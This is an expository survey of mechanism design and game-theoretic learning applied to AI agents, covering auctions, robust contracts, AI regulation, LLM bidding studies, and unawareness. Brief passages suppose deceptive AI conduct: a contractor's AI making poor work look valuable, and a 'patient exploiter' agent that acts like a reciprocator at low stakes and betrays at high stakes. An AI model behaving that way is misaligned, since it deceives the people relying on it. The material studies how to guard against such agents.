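Suppose two AI agents bid for a dataset. Each has a private estimate s, between 0 and 1, of the dataset's usefulness, and values the dataset at s plus g times the other agent's estimate.

If g = 0, values are private. Suppose the agent with the higher report wins and pays half of that report. With uniform estimates and an honest rival, an agent with value 0.6 that reports r wins with probability r, so its expected payoff is r(0.6 − r/2), which is highest at r = 0.6. Honesty is therefore a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. If high estimates are more common, so that the rival's estimate is below r with probability r², the same agent does best by reporting 0.8.

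If the winner pays the other agent's report instead, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other agent does. Bulow and Roberts (1989) explain that reporting less than its value changes an agent's result only when it loses an item it could have bought for less than that value, and reporting more does so only when it wins and pays more than its value.

If g = 1/2, each agent's information matters to the other. Suppose the higher report wins and the winner pays 1.5 times its rival's report. Agent i gains sᵢ + sⱼ/2 − 1.5sⱼ = sᵢ − sⱼ from winning against an honest rival, so it wants to win exactly when its own estimate is higher. Honesty is therefore an ex post equilibrium, but it is not a dominant strategy. For example, if an honest agent's estimate is 0.45 and its rival's is 0.2, but the rival reports 0.4, the honest agent pays 0.6 for a dataset worth 0.55 to it.

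| Standard | When honesty is best | What the winner pays |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian incentive compatibility | The others are honest and their types follow the assumed distribution | Half of its own report |
| Ex post incentive compatibility | The others are honest | 1.5 times the other's report |
| Dominant strategy | Always | The other's report |

With private values, ex post and dominant-strategy incentive compatibility are the same condition, because an agent doesn't care whether its rival's report is true.

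An auction with an honest equilibrium may also have dishonest ones. In *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, Bergemann and Morris (2009) study when the intended outcome is the only one left after agents repeatedly rule out bad strategies. They find that each agent's value must not depend too strongly on other agents' information. With n agents and values of the form used here, g must be below 1/(n − 1), so g = 1/2 is low enough for two agents but not for three.

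### Posted prices

A buyer and a seller can both have a dominant strategy if somebody posts a price in advance and they trade only if both accept it. Hagerty and Rogerson show in *Robust Trading Mechanisms* (1987) that this is essentially the only way to give both traders a dominant strategy if the buyer's payment goes entirely to the seller and neither trader ever loses by taking part.

If the rules involve no lottery, the price has to be fixed before either trader reports. If it depended on the buyer's report, the buyer would make whichever report led to trade at the lowest price, and a similar argument applies to the seller. With a lottery, the price can depend on the reports. For example, if the buyer reports v and the seller reports c, they can trade at the average of the two with probability v − c. This gives them the same chance of trade and the same average price as a posted price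 drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

If the buyer's and seller's values are both uniform between 0 and 1, a price of 1/2 leads to trade with probability 1/4. Buyers who accept this price have an average value of 3/4, and sellers who accept it have an average value of 1/4, so the expected gain is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The expected gain is only 1/12 with the random price, 9/64 with the best Bayesian mechanism, and 1/6 with full efficiency.

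Whoever sets the price needs to know the distribution, even though the traders don't. In the uniform case, a price of 0.2 yields expected gains from trade of 0.08. If all values are below 0.4, a price of 1/2 yields nothing because no buyer would accept it.

The gap between 1/8 and 9/64 arises because the buyer's payment must equal the seller's receipt in every trade. Suppose an outsider lets them trade whenever v − c is at least 1/4, charges the buyer c + 1/4 and pays the seller v − 1/4. Neither trader can influence its own price, so honesty is a dominant strategy, and the expected gain is 9/64. The outsider pays out (v − c) − 1/2 on each trade, which averages zero with uniform values. More generally, Kushnir shows that every Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism in his setting has a dominant-strategy counterpart that gives each type the same expected payoff and produces at least as much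 total surplus. But an outsider who assumes the wrong distribution could lose money. *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade* (Schwartz and Wen, 2018) describes a mechanism that runs a budget surplus and still yields higher expected gains than any posted price.

Posted prices also help when the designer doesn't know how well the traders reason. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) replaces equilibrium play with the level-k model and shows that only random posted prices remain incentive compatible if the designer can't observe the traders' levels. For agents that bargain over several goods at once, *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices* (Hagen and Hernando-Veciana, 2021) proves a result like Hagerty and Rogerson's for mechanisms without lotteries.

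### Paying for work done by unknown methods

In 2015, Gabriel Carroll studied a principal who hires an agent while knowing only some of the agent's methods. The principal wants the contract that guarantees the principal the highest payoff, whatever other methods the agent may have. Carroll proved that this contract pays the agent a fixed share of output.

Suppose a company hires a contractor that runs its own AI system. One known method costs the contractor 25 and produces output worth 50 or 150 with equal probability. If the contractor gets half of the output, it earns an average of 50 − 25 = 25 from the known method. It will switch only to a method that earns it at least 25 on average. Any such method has an average output of at least 50, so the company is guaranteed an average of at least 25.

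A bonus of 100 whenever output reaches 150 would, like the share contract, leave the company 50 on average under the known method. But the contractor might have a free method that produces 150 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. The bonus contract pays it 25 on average for using that method, as much as it would earn from the known one, while the company gets only (150 − 100)/4 = 12.5. With a share contract, the contractor can't increase its pay without also increasing the company's income.

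In general, if the known method has average output E and cost c, a share α guarantees the company

(1 − α)(E − c/α)

The company's guarantee is highest at α = √(c/E), which is one half in the example. It holds only if the company measures output correctly. An AI system that could make poor work look valuable would raise the contractor's pay without helping the company.

### One more bidder instead of a known distribution

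A seller who knows the distribution of bidders' values can use it to set a reserve price, below which it won't sell. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved in 1996 that, under certain conditions, the seller would earn at least as much on average by adding one more bidder and setting no reserve. For example, if values are uniform between 0 and 1, a seller with two bidders does best with a reserve of 1/2, which earns 5/12 on average. A second-price auction with three bidders and no reserve earns 1/2 on average.

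To see why, suppose a seller with three bidders runs the best possible auction for two of them and gives the item to the third for free if neither buys it. The seller earns exactly as much as in the best two-bidder auction and always hands over the item. Under the theorem's conditions, a second-price auction with all three bidders earns the most of any mechanism that always gives the item to one of the three, so it earns at least as much as the best two-bidder auction.

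The theorem assumes that bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution and that this distribution is "regular". Roughly, this means that as the seller lowers its price to sell more often, each further sale adds less revenue. The result can fail without regularity. If a bidder's value is 100 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, a seller with one bidder can ask for 100 and earn 10 on average, while a second-price auction with two bidders earns only 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. The extra bidder must also be a real competitor, but two copies of one AI model with the same information might have almost identical values or coordinate their bids.

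### When agents know several things that matter to others

Ex post incentive compatibility becomes very restrictive when each agent's type has several dimensions and affects other agents' payoffs. Suppose agent A knows the quality q of a dataset and a benefit b that only A can get from it. The dataset is worth q + b to A and 2q to agent B. If q = 1 and b = 3, it is worth 4 to A and 2 to B, so A should get it. If q = 3 and b = 1, it is worth 4 to A and 6 to B, so B should get it. But A values the dataset at 4 in both cases, so a payment rule can make A indifferent between the two reports but can't give it a strict reason to reveal which case is true.

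*The Limits of Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn, Moldovanu and Zame, 2006) covers more than efficient rules. It shows that, for almost all payoff functions of this kind, if agents care about the whole outcome and the rule uses no lottery, a rule is ex post incentive compatible only if it chooses the same outcome whatever the agents report. Private values are one exception. Auctions in which each bidder cares only about what it receives can be another, so the result applies most directly to decisions that affect everyone, such as whether several developers should pause. An AI developer's type might well include both its capability and what it knows about shared risks.

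The designer also needs a correct list of possible payoffs, because a mechanism that works for all beliefs can still fail when an agent's payoffs are not on the list. For example, truthful bidding is no longer a dominant strategy in a second-price auction if a bidder wants its rival to do badly. If the bidder values the item at 0.5 and the rival values it at 0.9, bidding 0.85 instead of 0.5 still loses but cuts the rival's profit from 0.4 to 0.05.

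### Regulating a developer that learns in private

A regulator may not know what an AI developer will discover about the risks of its technology, or how quickly. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule that gives the regulator the highest guaranteed payoff, whatever the developer learns. The rule they find combines a fixed tax for taking part with a hard quota on development, with no further tax below the quota.

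In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the developer and regulator start with the same prior about which it is. The developer privately learns more about this as it advances, can't undo what it has developed, and always prefers to go at least as far as the regulator would. Suppose the prior is one half and development can reach any level l up to 10. If the technology is beneficial, the developer and the public each gain l. If it is harmful, the developer loses 0.1l² and the public loses 0.4l². Without further information, the developer would choose a level of 5 and the regulator would choose 1.25.

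The robust quota is 2, the level that maximises the sum of the two expected payoffs under the prior, l − 0.25l². The tax equals the developer's entire expected gain at that quota, 0.8. The public's expected payoff from development at the quota is 0.2, so with the tax the regulator is guaranteed an expected payoff of at least 1.

The tax doesn't rise with development, so it doesn't affect when a developer with bad news stops. The regulator would agree with that decision, since it always prefers to stop no later than the developer. The quota limits a developer with good news. Suppose the probability that the technology is beneficial rises to 0.6. The developer would now like to continue to 7.5, where the public's expected payoff is −4.5, compared with 0.56 at the quota. If the probability rises to 0.9, both the developer and the public would gain from going further. But a developer whose probability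 is 0.6 would claim it is 0.9, so the regulator holds both types of developer to the quota.

Without a hard limit on development, for example under a tax on each unit, the worst case can be arbitrarily bad for the regulator. In that worst case, the developer learns nothing at first and then watches for a disaster. Each step without a disaster makes the developer just optimistic enough to continue, although the regulator would prefer to stop.

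Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a fixed tax and a quota remain optimal if the regulator knows only that the developer's payoff function belongs to some set. The tax must then be low enough for the least eager developer in the set. If the regulator learns too, it should adjust the quota, but only in response to its own beliefs. A regulator with more expertise can therefore permit more development when the evidence supports it.

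The regulator still needs a prior for how likely the technology is to be harmful, and it must be able to observe how far development has gone. The model also has only one developer, so it omits the risk that a firm breaks the quota because it fears a rival will.

### Do language models find the dominant strategy?

An agent with a dominant strategy doesn't need to predict its rivals, but it still has to recognise the strategy. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares five language models, each bidding against copies of itself, with people in published experiments. The table shows the average distance from the theoretically correct bid, as a percentage of the average correct bid, when values are private and independent. The human figures are reconstructed from summary statistics.

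| Bidder | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the correct bid depends on how rivals' values are distributed. People and three of the models came much closer to the correct bid in the auction where they had a dominant strategy. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model, bid almost exactly the correct amount in both auctions.

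In second-price auctions, people tend to bid too much, while most of the models that made errors bid too little. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) found a likely reason in the short plans that models wrote before bidding. The most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. For GPT-4o, 66% of plans for first-price auctions and 68% of plans for second-price auctions were to bid below its value.

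GPT-4o bid closer to its value in an ascending clock auction. The price rises step by step, each bidder decides whether to stay, and the last one left pays the price at which its final rival dropped out. While the price is below its value, a bidder can't lose money by staying or make any by leaving, so it can see that staying is safe without considering what its rivals might do. With values from $0 to $49, GPT-4o's average bid was $3.30 below its value in the sealed auction and $0.50 below in the clock auction.

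Zhu and colleagues also tried changing only the instructions. Telling models that their bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.95, but this was no longer significant at the 5% level after correcting for all twenty prompts tested. Asking them to think about their rivals' bids raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93. The tests used old models because they still made mistakes, while more capable models already bid close to truthfully.

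A designer can't assume that incentive-compatible rules will make every model honest. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two Llama models faced the same mechanism 30 times each. The newer model's winning bid equalled its true value every time, but the older model's did so only once. The departures from honesty were small enough that the outcome was still efficient in every trial.

Honesty also doesn't prove that a model has understood its incentives. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rank employers, schools or nurseries under several matching procedures. The models were honest much more often than people in comparable experiments. But top trading cycles, a procedure in which honesty is a dominant strategy, didn't always produce more honest rankings than a version of deferred acceptance in which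 lying can improve a participant's match. Some of this honesty may therefore be a habit of reporting the preferences stated in the prompt, and training that rewards a model for getting better results for its owner might remove it.

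## Learning when the true type is missing from the model

Most interactions have no dominant strategy, so an agent has to learn what its opponent will do. Bayesian learning is reliable only if the prior assigns some probability to the opponent's actual behaviour.

### The grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who know their own payoffs in an infinitely repeated game but not each other's strategies. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to its beliefs. Game theorists say a prior contains a grain of truth if it gives the others' actual strategies some positive probability, however small. If every player's prior meets this condition, the players' predictions become accurate, and play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best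 response to the others.

A small probability is enough because it limits how often a player can be badly wrong. Suppose A's prior gives a probability of 1/1,000 to the AI agent's actual strategy, which never randomises. That strategy determines every move the agent makes, so the probability A gives to the agent's whole sequence of moves never falls below 1/1,000. Each time A gives the agent's next move a probability of one half or less, the probability of the sequence at least halves. Ten halvings would take it below 1/1,000, so A can make at most nine such errors, however long the game lasts.

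The condition is harder to meet when both players are learning, because each player's best response must be among the strategies the other considers possible. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Kalai and Lehrer that meets it. Two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each thinks the other will cooperate until some date, or for ever, but will defect permanently once anyone has defected. A player with these beliefs does best to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and to defect from then on. That plan is one of the strategies the other player considers possible.

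In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out that adding tit-for-tat to the list removes this property. After both players have defected, one of them might want to cooperate once to find out whether the other is playing tit-for-tat, but no strategy on the longer list cooperates at that point.

### Why rational players are hard to predict

In 1997, the economist John Nachbar argued that the grain of truth condition is very hard to meet in some games, such as matching pennies. In that game, two players each show heads or tails, and one player wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ.

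Suppose each player believes the other shows heads with a fixed but unknown probability. A player's estimate of that probability will almost never be exactly the value that makes heads and tails equally good. Each player therefore shows one side with certainty and switches when its estimate crosses that value, so neither uses the fixed random strategy that the other assumes.

A richer list doesn't easily solve the problem. According to Wyeth and colleagues, Nachbar showed that in games like this one, no class of strategies can have all four of these properties:

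- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class includes simple variants of each strategy, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- For every strategy that randomises, the class includes a deterministic one that picks only moves to which the first gives more than some minimum probability.
- Each player has a nearly best response within the class.

If A's best response is deterministic and belongs to the class, the class also includes a strategy that makes the same calculations as A and always shows the side that beats A. A cannot learn to predict this strategy, because A would then start to win, and the strategy beats A in every round.

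Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a similar conclusion without restricting the players' priors or learning rules. They add a small random amount to each payoff before play begins, and each player sees only its own payoffs. Suppose the player who wants to match gets 1.02 for matching on heads, 0.97 for matching on tails and 0 otherwise. This player is indifferent between heads and tails only if it thinks the other will show heads with probability exactly 0.97/1.99, or about 48.7%.

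A rational player randomises only when it is exactly indifferent between the two sides. Its forecast of the other's move depends on its prior and the moves so far, not on its own random payoffs, so the chance that the forecast leaves it exactly indifferent is zero. If the players care only about the current round, each therefore shows one side with certainty. If both forecasts were accurate, each player would know the other's move and the one about to lose would switch, so at least one forecast must be badly wrong.

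Foster and Young prove that the problem remains when players care about the future. When the random amounts are small enough, at least one player almost certainly never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium. An outside observer may still see regularities, because the long-run share of heads can approach its equilibrium value even though the players keep mispredicting each other.

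The theorem assumes that players maximise exactly and learn only from observed actions. A developer that could inspect its rival's AI system would have other evidence. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* relaxes the assumption of exact maximisation by letting players use nearly best replies, so they can randomise without being exactly indifferent between actions. Each player tests a hypothesis against recent play and adopts a new one if it fails.

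### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues construct a class that includes every strategy a computer can carry out, as well as best responses to priors over the class itself. The main obstacle is that two programs that predict each other by simulation may never finish. To avoid this, every program in the class can consult a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that reports whether a program will output heads with a probability above a given number, even if that program also consults the oracle.

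A program could try to defeat the oracle by asking whether the program itself is more likely to show heads than tails, then doing the opposite. Any definite answer would be false. But the oracle may answer at random when the true probability of heads equals the threshold in the question, which here is one half. If it says "yes" half the time, the program shows heads half the time, so the oracle's rules allow the random answer.

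A player can use the oracle to find out which of its actions is worth more. When two actions are worth the same, the oracle's random answer decides the move, so rational players can end up randomising in matching pennies. Nachbar's result doesn't apply to the class because some of its random strategies have no deterministic counterpart of the kind he requires. Foster and Young's doesn't apply because the class contains only countably many strategies and doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs.

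No computer program can be a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that one such oracle is "limit computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of answers that converge to the oracle's. Nobody can tell how close the current answer is, so an agent that must act by a deadline has no guarantee that the answer it uses is accurate.

Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 paper didn't fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply a proof for known repeated games and extend the oracle to games with more than two actions. They acknowledge that all players must use the same oracle, which they find hard to justify except perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of one mind. There is no obvious reason to expect AI systems from rival developers to share an oracle.

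If the players don't know the rules of the game, even a grain of truth may not be enough. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always shows heads. Each could do better, but each has a prior that assigns very high probability to losing all future rewards if it departs from its routine. They therefore never experiment and don't find out that this belief is false.

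Thompson sampling solves this problem. The player draws an environment from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that players who do this come arbitrarily close to best responses in any computable game. But acting on a hypothesis that may be false carries the same risk of serious damage as BPR+'s exploratory moves.

### Where the posterior settles when every type is wrong

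A model with a short list of types is usually misspecified, meaning that its hypotheses don't include the truth. Suppose an AI agent returns 70% of favours, but A's list contains only the steady type, which returns 90%, and the erratic type, which returns 50%. A watches the agent deal with others, so A's choices don't affect what A sees.

Each returned favour multiplies the odds of the steady type by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each failure to return one multiplies the odds of the erratic type by 0.5/0.1 = 5. After 70 returns and 30 failures, the odds in favour of the erratic type have grown by a factor of 5³⁰/1.8⁷⁰, or about 1,260, so A is now almost certain of the erratic type, even though it is wrong.

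The Kullback–Leibler divergence explains why A settles on 50%, although 70% is equally far from both figures. If the true rate is q and a type's rate is h, the divergence is

D(q, h) = q · ln(q/h) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − h))

This is how much faster, on average, the data's log probability falls under the type than under the truth. It is 0.154 per round for the steady type and 0.082 for the erratic type, so the log odds of the erratic type grow by an average of 0.071 per round, or 7.1 over 100 rounds. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under general conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. The two types fit equally well if the agent returns about 73% of favours. A settles on the erratic type if the rate is lower than that and on the steady type if it is higher.

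The log odds grow only on average, and luck can outweigh that growth for many rounds. The steady type still has a 22% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds and about a 1% chance after 1,000.

As Albrecht and colleagues showed for completing tasks, a wrong posterior matters only if it leads to unsuitable actions. If A gains 3 from a returned favour and loses 4 otherwise, sharing with an agent that returns 70% of favours is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.9 per round. But A thinks it is worth −0.5, so A withholds and misses the gain. The opposite error can be worse. If the agent instead returns 80% of favours, A becomes convinced that the agent is the steady type. If A would lose 18 from an unreturned favour, A expects to gain 0.9 per round from sharing but loses 1.2 on average.

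### When the player's own actions shape the data

When A's actions affect what it observes, they also affect which type fits best. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) defines an equilibrium for this case. Each player's strategy is the best one given its belief, and that belief gives positive probability only to the hypotheses that best fit the data the players' strategies produce. Fit again means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence. Ordinary Nash equilibrium is the special case in which every player's model is correct.

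Suppose A can make the AI agent a small or a large loan in each round. A gains 1 if the agent repays a small loan and loses 1 if it doesn't. With a large loan, A gains 3 if the agent repays and loses 7 if it doesn't. The agent repays 80% of small loans and 60% of large ones, but A assumes that it repays both at the same rate, which is either 90% or 50%.

If A thinks the repayment rate is 90%, it prefers large loans, from which it expects to earn 2 instead of the 0.8 it expects from small ones. If it thinks the rate is 50%, it prefers small loans. While A makes small loans, the agent repays 80% of them, so A becomes more confident in the 90% rate and switches to large loans. The agent then repays only 60%, and A switches back. In the long run, A makes large loans 34% of the time. The overall repayment rate is then about 73%, which fits both hypotheses equally well. A earns an average of 0.06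 per round, although it would earn 0.6 if it made only small loans. More data won't help, because A's model assumes that loan size doesn't affect repayment.

If the agent instead repaid 60% of small loans and 80% of large ones, A could settle on either size. If A started with small loans, it would become convinced that the repayment rate was 50% and might never try a large one. It would then earn 0.2 per round instead of the 1 it would earn from large loans.

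### Tests, fallbacks and wider types

HBA's statistical test can reject every type on the list, because it judges each type without comparing it with the others. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) point out in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* that the test, unlike most tests of statistical models, doesn't assume that each action is independent of earlier ones.

In the 70% example, A could reject both types by counting returned favours. The erratic type would return at least 70 favours out of 100 about once in 25,000 trials, and the steady type would return 70 or fewer less than once in ten million. But 20 rounds would be too few, because after 14 returns the erratic type would still be plausible. Frequent testing also causes false alarms. If A runs a test with a 5% error rate on 20 separate batches of data, it has a 64% chance of rejecting a true type at least once. A count can also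 miss a wrong type, since an agent that returned exactly every second favour would pass as erratic.

If a test rejects every type, A still doesn't know what to believe instead. A could fall back on a safe strategy, such as withholding. This would avoid losing 1.2 per round to the agent that returns 80% of favours, but would gain nothing with the agent that returns 70%, because A's wrong posterior already makes it withhold. A may also have no safe action if a rival can do harm whatever A does.

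Another remedy is to make each type cover a range of behaviour. In *Robust Stochastic Bayesian Games for Behavior Space Coverage*, Bernhard and Knoll (2020) divide all physically possible behaviour into such ranges. Their planner assumes the worst case within each range and weights the ranges by their posterior probabilities. In the sharing game, A could use five types, each covering 20 percentage points. The posterior would settle on the range from 60% to 80%. At the worst rate in this range, sharing is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.2, so A shares and earns the true average of 0.9. If the range were instead 50% to 75%, the worst case would be −0.5 and A would withhold.

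Bernhard and Knoll tested the method in two driving simulations, with 200 trials for each planner. In the first, nine agents had to pass the same crossing without colliding, and each type was a range of gaps that another agent might want to leave. With at least eight types, the robust planner had no collisions and succeeded significantly more often than an ordinary Bayesian planner with the same types. A planner that assumed the worst over the whole space of behaviours usually ran out of time. In one version of the task, 16 types were enough for the robust planner to match a planner that knew the other agents' true behaviour. The robust planner's performance declined with more than 16 types, which Bernhard and Knoll attribute to less stable beliefs.

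The second simulation involved changing lanes in dense traffic. The other drivers varied in five ways, but types based on their desired speed alone worked well, and adding their preferred following distance didn't help. The robust planner was only slightly better than the ordinary one. In both simulations, the other agents followed the same kind of rule that the planner assumed, with unknown settings. The results show that the method can handle variation within a known kind of behaviour, but not that it can handle a driver who follows a different rule.

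A prior over all computer programs would cover far more. One version, which Leike and colleagues mention, gives a program a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description. By the halving argument above, A could then assign a probability of one half or less to a deterministic opponent's actual move at most K times. This limit is useful for a short program, but if an AI agent's shortest description took a billion bits, the limit would be a billion such errors.

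### A type that waits for higher stakes

None of these remedies would expose a patient exploiter, which returns every small favour and keeps the first valuable one. While the favours are small, it behaves like a reciprocator, so a test gives no grounds to reject the reciprocator type and switch to the fallback. If the types are ranges of return rates, the exploiter and a real reciprocator both fall in the highest range.

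A prior over all programs includes this exploiter, but small favours still can't change its odds relative to a reciprocator. Suppose the exploiter's program is ten bits longer because it needs an extra instruction about the stakes. The odds against it start at 1,024 to 1 and are the same after a thousand small favours. If these are the only two possibilities and A gains 3 from a valuable favour, A would risk a loss of up to 3,072. In a programming language where the extra instruction took five bits, A would risk only 96. The limit depends on how A measures the length of programs, not on anything it has learned about AI agents.

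This is compatible with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which allows a limited number of errors, because the exploiter needs only one. A designer could guard against the exploiter by letting every type's worst case include a betrayal at stakes A hasn't yet observed. If the possible loss were large enough, A would then refuse to share anything valuable with any agent it hadn't already trusted at those stakes, including a true reciprocator.

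## Unawareness: types that a player has not conceived

A patient exploiter is dangerous even when A has considered that type, because small favours don't change the probability A assigns to it. If A has never thought of such a type, A also has no reason to limit the stakes. Game theorists call this unawareness, and the Bayesian games discussed so far can't represent it.

### How unawareness differs from zero probability

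Suppose an AI agent returns small favours but would use a large resource to damage A's other systems. A might leave this type out of its calculations because it considered the type and gave it zero probability, or because it had never thought of such an agent. A might also suspect that its list of types is incomplete without being able to say what is missing.

An A that dismissed the type and an A that never thought of it make the same choices, but they react differently when somebody mentions it. Only the A that never thought of it learns something new, and it may change its plans even if nobody offers any evidence. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a doctor who practised decades before AIDS appeared. She didn't foresee the disease, but if someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know.

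*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) uses two diseases to illustrate the difference between giving a possibility zero probability and not having conceived of it. When the French tried to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but thought they were unrelated, which amounts to giving a link between them zero probability. Syphilis was a consequence of sex that Europeans had not conceived of before they reached the New World.

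### Why ordinary models leave no room for unawareness

Most models of knowledge start with a set Ω of states, each a full description of how the world might be. An event is a set of states. K(E) is the set of states in which a player knows that event E has happened, and U(E) is the set of states in which the player is unaware of E. Dekel and colleagues prove that U(E) is always empty if the model meets four conditions:

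- Plausibility: a player that is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that it doesn't know E.
- KU introspection: a player never knows that it is unaware of a particular event E.
- AU introspection: a player that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.
- Necessitation: a player always knows Ω, meaning that it knows everything that is true in every state.

Suppose A is unaware of E. By AU introspection, A is also unaware of U(E). Plausibility, applied to U(E), then means that A doesn't know that it doesn't know U(E). But by KU introspection, "A doesn't know U(E)" is true in every state, so this statement is the event Ω. A therefore doesn't know Ω, which contradicts necessitation. In symbols, with ¬ for "not", ⊆ for "is contained in" and ∅ for the empty set,

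U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Dropping necessitation doesn't help if A still knows whatever follows from what it knows. Every event implies Ω, so if A doesn't know Ω, it knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues consider a weaker condition, that a player aware of E knows obvious truths about E, such as "either E or not E". If this condition replaces necessitation, a player that is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

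Economists had tried to model unawareness by letting players overlook their own ignorance. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, a dog would bark at a human intruder and a cat would howl at an intruding dog. Sherlock Holmes hears neither and concludes that there was no intruder. Watson doesn't draw this conclusion from the silence and still thinks there may have been one. He doesn't know that there was a human intruder, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it. This looks like unawareness of a human intruder, but in the same model Watson is aware that he is unaware of one, which violates AU introspection.

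Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the assumptions that every statement is true or false in every state, and that whether a player knows a statement depends only on the states in which it is true. "Either it is raining or it isn't" and "either the agent sabotages large projects or it doesn't" are both true in every state, so the model treats them as the same event. A player that knows the first must therefore know the second, even if it has never thought of sabotage. An ordinary Bayesian game has the same limitation because the players know which types Harsanyi's lottery can draw. A modeller can make A give a type zero probability but can't make A unaware of it.

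Some researchers dispute the theorem's significance. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that ordinary state spaces may well be able to represent two of them. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that necessitation can't be used to refute the ordinary model, because unawareness violates necessitation. He proposes a revised condition that allows unawareness. The dispute affects how a modeller represents A, but under any of these models an unaware A can't put the missing type on its own list.

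### States with different vocabularies

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, replace the single state space with several linked spaces, each describing a different set of facts. Suppose two facts matter: whether the agent returns small favours, and whether it does damage when it has a large resource. The richest space has four states, one for each combination. Two poorer spaces describe only one fact each and have two states each, and the poorest has a single state that describes neither. Projections map each state in a richer space to the state in a poorer space that matches it on the facts the poorer space describes.

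If A is unaware of possible damage, every state it considers possible belongs to the space that describes only small favours. In those states, the statement "the agent does damage" is neither true nor false. The statement "A doesn't know that it is unaware of the damage" is true only in states that can describe damage, so A need not know it. The proof of the impossibility theorem therefore no longer works. Heifetz and colleagues' model satisfies plausibility and both introspection conditions, and players still know whatever follows from what they know.

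Players can have different vocabularies, and each can have beliefs about what the others are aware of. Heifetz and colleagues use this to explain a trade that ordinary theory rules out. The owner of a firm worth 100 knows the firm may face a lawsuit but is unaware of a possible innovation. A buyer is aware of the innovation but not of the lawsuit. The owner thinks the firm is worth at most 100, and the buyer thinks it is worth at least 100, so both are happy to trade at 100. In an ordinary model, each would take the other's willingness to trade as a warning. Here the owner can't infer a possible innovation from the buyer's offer, because the owner has never thought of one. Similarly, if an AI agent is eager to get a resource, A won't infer a use for it that A hasn't conceived.

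Meier and Schipper (2014), in *Bayesian games with unawareness and unawareness perfection*, define Bayesian games with this kind of structure and prove that these games have equilibria. They also show that an equilibrium of an ordinary game is robust to doubts about which actions opponents are aware of if and only if it is not weakly dominated. An equilibrium is weakly dominated if some player in it uses a strategy when another is never worse for that player and sometimes better.

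For example, suppose A can ask for a free deposit before sharing. If the agent returns the favour, A gets 3 with or without the deposit. If the agent keeps the resource, A gets 0 with the deposit and −2 without it. When A is certain that the agent will return the favour, sharing without a deposit can be part of an equilibrium. But if there is any chance that the agent doesn't realise it can return the favour, A does better to ask for the deposit.

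### Learning about an unlisted move

*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) represents unawareness of moves by giving each player its own view of the game tree, which can change during play. Its first example can be read as a version of the sharing game. If A withholds computing time, A and the AI agent each get a payoff of 1. If A shares it, the agent can work alone, which gives A 0 and the agent 2, or use a joint method, which gives A 2 and the agent 3.

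If A has never heard of the joint method, A expects 0 from sharing and withholds. Once A learns of the method, A can see that the agent would prefer it, and so shares. A's payoff rises from 1 to 2 and the agent's rises from 1 to 3, so the agent gains by telling A about the method.

A might know about the method but doubt whether the agent does. If the agent is unaware of it with probability p, sharing is worth 2(1 − p) to A, which is more than 1 only if p is below one half. When p is higher, A withholds even if the agent knows about the method. The agent then gains by mentioning it, because this shows A that the agent is aware of it.

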